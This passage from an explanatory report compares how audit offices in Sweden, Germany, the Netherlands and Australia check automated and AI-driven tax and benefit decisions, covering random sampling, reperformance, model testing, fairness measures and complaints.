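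The auditors didn't credit automation with the saving, because the agency had probably automated the process in the 1980s. More recently, the agency had moved staff from individuals' returns to businesses' returns and changed how it recorded costs internally. It couldn't tell the auditors how much of the saving came from each change. Some of the saving may therefore have come from having fewer people check individuals' returns.

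The results on control were much worse. The Tax Agency picks returns for manual checks by risk, but the auditors found that it checked too few, given how many deductions people claimed and how often these were wrong. Caseworkers skipped some of the checks the system assigned to them, and the agency didn't regularly follow up the results. The exact figures are secret. An internal analysis in 2019 had already cast doubt on whether the agency's checks were credible.

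Caseworkers were also supposed to deal only with the points the software raised, not review the whole return. At the Social Insurance Agency, a caseworker who suspected another error was supposed to leave it and trust the system to flag it. This makes treatment more uniform, but a caseworker who notices a mistake may have no authority to act on it.

### The returns that nobody sampled

Sweden's Tax Agency checked a random sample of decided cases to estimate how much tax it was losing. But the sample excluded returns that taxpayers had approved without changing the pre-filled form. Software alone decides all of these returns. Some Swedes have failed to report income because they assumed that the form already contained everything, and the sample would have missed them.

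In its defence, the agency said it tested its IT systems thoroughly every year and had found no programming errors in final tax decisions. It attributed the remaining mistakes mainly to wrong information from taxpayers and others. The tests are a good reason to trust the arithmetic, but they don't show that the decisions are right. The Social Insurance Agency hadn't found any programming errors in parental benefit either. But when it checked 1,000 random cases in 2016, 10% contained a mistake and 2% of the days it had paid for were wrong, because the software had applied the rules properly to incorrect claims.

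Until 2018, the Transport Agency checked a random sample of the learner's permits that its software had granted on its own. The agency says it never found an error, and it then stopped checking. Stopping is easier to defend for permits, which depend on certificates from opticians and doctors, than for income tax, where people can gain money by misreporting.

The English summary of the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) recommends that all three audited agencies check whether their automated decisions are correct. It also recommends that the Tax Agency review its manual checks, monitor their results and clarify who is responsible for automated decisions. The Tax Agency had considered its director-general formally responsible because nobody had delegated the responsibility.

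The government replied to the Swedish parliament in February 2021, according to a committee report (Riksdagen, 2021). In a later follow-up of audits from 2019 and 2020, Riksrevisionen (2024) concluded that its performance audits usually produce results. That conclusion is about its audits in general and isn't evidence that the Tax Agency now samples unchanged returns.

### What a random sample gives an auditor in Germany

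German law in principle addresses the problem that the Swedish auditors found, because it requires officials to fully review some randomly chosen returns, including ones that the software would have passed. Each state runs its own tax offices, and the state's audit court examines them. In 2020, the audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate reported that the state had cut the share of returns randomly chosen for review from 3% to 2%.

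This cut matters little for an office with 50,000 returns. If officials found errors in 5% of the returns they reviewed, the margin of error would grow from about 1.1 to about 1.4 percentage points either way.

The estimate also depends on how accurately officials review the sample. An audit court could check their work by taking 200 returns they had passed and asking the taxpayers for evidence. If it found mistakes in 10 of them, the tax office's estimate of its error rate would be too low, and the court could estimate roughly by how much. This would take more work than reading the office's statistics, but far less than reviewing a new sample of all returns.

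### Six of nine Dutch algorithms fall short

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) began by writing a framework for auditing algorithms, in the broad sense of rules and instructions that a computer follows. It said that the more complex algorithms needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving them. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the *INTOSAI Journal* of the international organisation of national audit offices, the report published with the framework also examined how well government bodies knew and controlled their algorithms, and tested whether the framework was useful in practice.

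The framework starts from an algorithm's risks and attaches audit questions to each. According to extracts published by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, which is made up of European audit offices, the seriousness of a risk depends on the technique, the source and quality of the data, and the effect on citizens. One risk for the system that flagged Luis's return is that custody orders go out of date, so an auditor would ask how the authority knows that an order still describes where the child lives. The auditor would ask this whether a fixed rule or a learned model uses the order.

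The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* concluded in January 2021 that predictive and prescriptive algorithms had so far had a limited impact on citizens. The government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal that same month, and the conclusion has held up poorly. It is defensible if it refers only to the tax authority's risk model, since much of the harm came from how the authority applied the law. But it shows that a survey of algorithms can reveal little about what happens to people after the software selects them.

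In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit used its framework to test nine algorithms, each from a different government organisation. Six didn't meet the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Some algorithms only supported staff, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated the decision, including one for housing benefit, which, like tax, depends on a person's income.

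The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court chose the nine algorithms through a risk analysis, so the 67% failure rate can't be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general. An algorithm that failed a requirement didn't necessarily make wrong decisions, though poor safeguards may create a risk of discrimination or leave data insecure.

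The Court also warned that switching off an algorithm can be risky. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The IRS could face a similar problem if it had to switch off a high-impact model that picks returns for audit. It would still need some way to pick them, and the old way might be worse.

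By October 2024, the Court had extended its work to the whole of central government. It counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. These figures don't show whether practice had improved since 2022, because the first audit examined a few systems closely, while the second checked whether many systems had been assessed at all.

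### Three quarters of Australian models without an ethics assessment

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined whether the tax office (ATO) had effective arrangements for adopting AI. The auditors looked at governance, how the ATO designs and deploys its models, and how it monitors them. They rated all three "partly effective".

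Auditors found that 74% of the Australian Taxation Office's (ATO's) AI models in production had no completed data ethics assessment as of August 2024. That is about 32 models if the ATO still had the 43 it had in production that May. The auditors also found that the ATO had not clearly defined how to test, review and approve models before use. They concluded that such weaknesses make it harder for the ATO to show that its models are fair, reliable and open to challenge, but they did not conclude that the models were unfair.

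Monitoring was weak too. The auditors saw no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models the ATO built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, according to Accountants Daily's *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI*. The ATO did some monitoring of its models for work-related expenses, but didn't report a baseline. If, for example, 60% of the claims a model picks out turn out to be wrong, nobody can tell whether it has helped without knowing what the share was before the ATO started using the model.

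The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) agreed to all seven recommendations. In its published reply, *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on governance of AI* (2025), it says it uses AI only in limited ways. According to Global Government Forum's *Australian tax agency to implement audit report’s recommendations on AI governance* (2025), the ATO committed to joining up its automation and AI strategies, clarifying who is accountable, and reviewing its risk controls.

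The audit covered AI, chiefly the ATO's own models. It would not cover a fixed rule that sends a penalty notice to every director of a company in debt. The 74% figure therefore excludes such rules, even though one can affect tens of thousands of people a year.

The Australian National Audit Office has since suggested two further audits. Its *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* describes an audit that could examine how the ATO governs its data and analysis. Its *Management of automated decision-making* describes an audit of automated decisions at Services Australia, the welfare agency that inherited Robodebt. The second audit would come closer to examining what happens to individual people, but it doesn't concern tax.

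### Testing the model itself

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which covers tests of both a model and its documentation. Three of these tests are useful for tax.

An auditor can rerun the model with the code, settings and data that the authority says it used, then compare the new scores with the originals. Suppose she does this for 10,000 returns and 400 scores differ. The authority may have used another version of the model, changed the data or failed to record a manual adjustment. If all 10,000 match, she knows that the documents describe the model the authority used, though the model's scores may still be poor.

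An auditor can also test the model on cases that the developers didn't use to build it. A model may learn chance patterns in its training data that don't recur. If 80% of the returns it flags contain errors among the old cases but only 55% among the new ones, the authority has overestimated its accuracy. The test requires knowing which of the new returns actually contain errors. If the authority treats a taxpayer's failure to reply as proof of an error, as the IRS did in its no-change rate, the new data will contain the same mistake.

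The third test compares error rates between groups. The result can depend on which rate the auditor chooses, as this invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returns with errors | 100 | 300 |
| Returns with errors that the model flags | 80 | 240 |
| Correct returns that the model flags | 90 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False detection rate | 53% | 23% |

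The model catches 80% of the errors in both groups and flags 10% of the correct returns in both, so by those measures it treats them equally. But 53% of the people flagged in Group A had filed correct returns, compared with 23% in Group B, because errors are rarer in Group A. When groups make errors at different rates, only a perfect model can equalise all three measures. Auditors therefore have to say which measure they are using and why.

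The Swedish auditors don't describe any of these tests. They could have rerun fixed rules, but no learned model was making tax decisions. The 2022 Dutch audit came closer because it judged individual algorithms, but its main result counts unmet requirements rather than wrong outputs. The Australian Auditor-General says her office will concentrate on governance while it builds the skills to test in more depth how AI tools work in practice.

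This is partly because these tests require specialists and access to confidential tax data, and comparing groups may require information the authority doesn't hold, such as race. But audit offices can examine how a model works, as GAO did when it found the scoring flaw in the Dependent Database.

### What each method would find

Suppose tax software assesses 1,000 people and gets 50 of the assessments wrong, 20 because a programmer entered the wrong income limit for a credit and 30 because an employer or bank supplied a wrong figure. An oversight body could look for these mistakes by reading documents, running the control again (reperformance), checking random cases or using complaints to an ombudsman.

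| Method | What it would probably find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | That nobody had tested the income limit or the employers' data | All 50 individual mistakes |
| Reperformance of all 1,000 cases, using a program written from the law | The 20 wrong income limits | The 30 wrong figures, because both programs would use them |
| Random check of 200 cases, with evidence from taxpayers | About 10 mistakes, perhaps 4 of the first kind and 6 of the second | About 40 mistakes, though it would give a rough error rate |
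| Complaints, if one person in ten complains | About 5 mistakes | About 45 mistakes, and the error rate |

Reperformance is most efficient for fixed rules, because an auditor who has written her own program can run it on every case. She has to base the program on the law, because rerunning the authority's code would reproduce any errors in it, such as a wrong income limit.

Of the four checks, only a random check estimates how often the system is wrong, whatever the cause. It costs more per case and can miss a rare mistake, whereas reperformance would find that mistake at once if it came from a misapplied rule.

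Relying on complaints is inexpensive and can expose problems that no auditor thought to look for. In the Swedish survey, agencies learned of wrong automated decisions from members of the public almost as often as from their own follow-up. But people have little reason to complain about a mistake in their favour, so an ombudsman would rarely hear about the parents who received too much benefit.

An ombudsman can also question whether a practice is lawful, even when the calculations are correct. Finland rewrote its law after a deputy ombudsman criticised automated tax decisions on that ground. In Australia, the Tax Ombudsman will review director penalty notices and examine whether the ATO considers illness or coercion before it makes someone pay a company's debt. Rerunning the program couldn't show this, since a program that doesn't take illness into account would give the same result every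 time.
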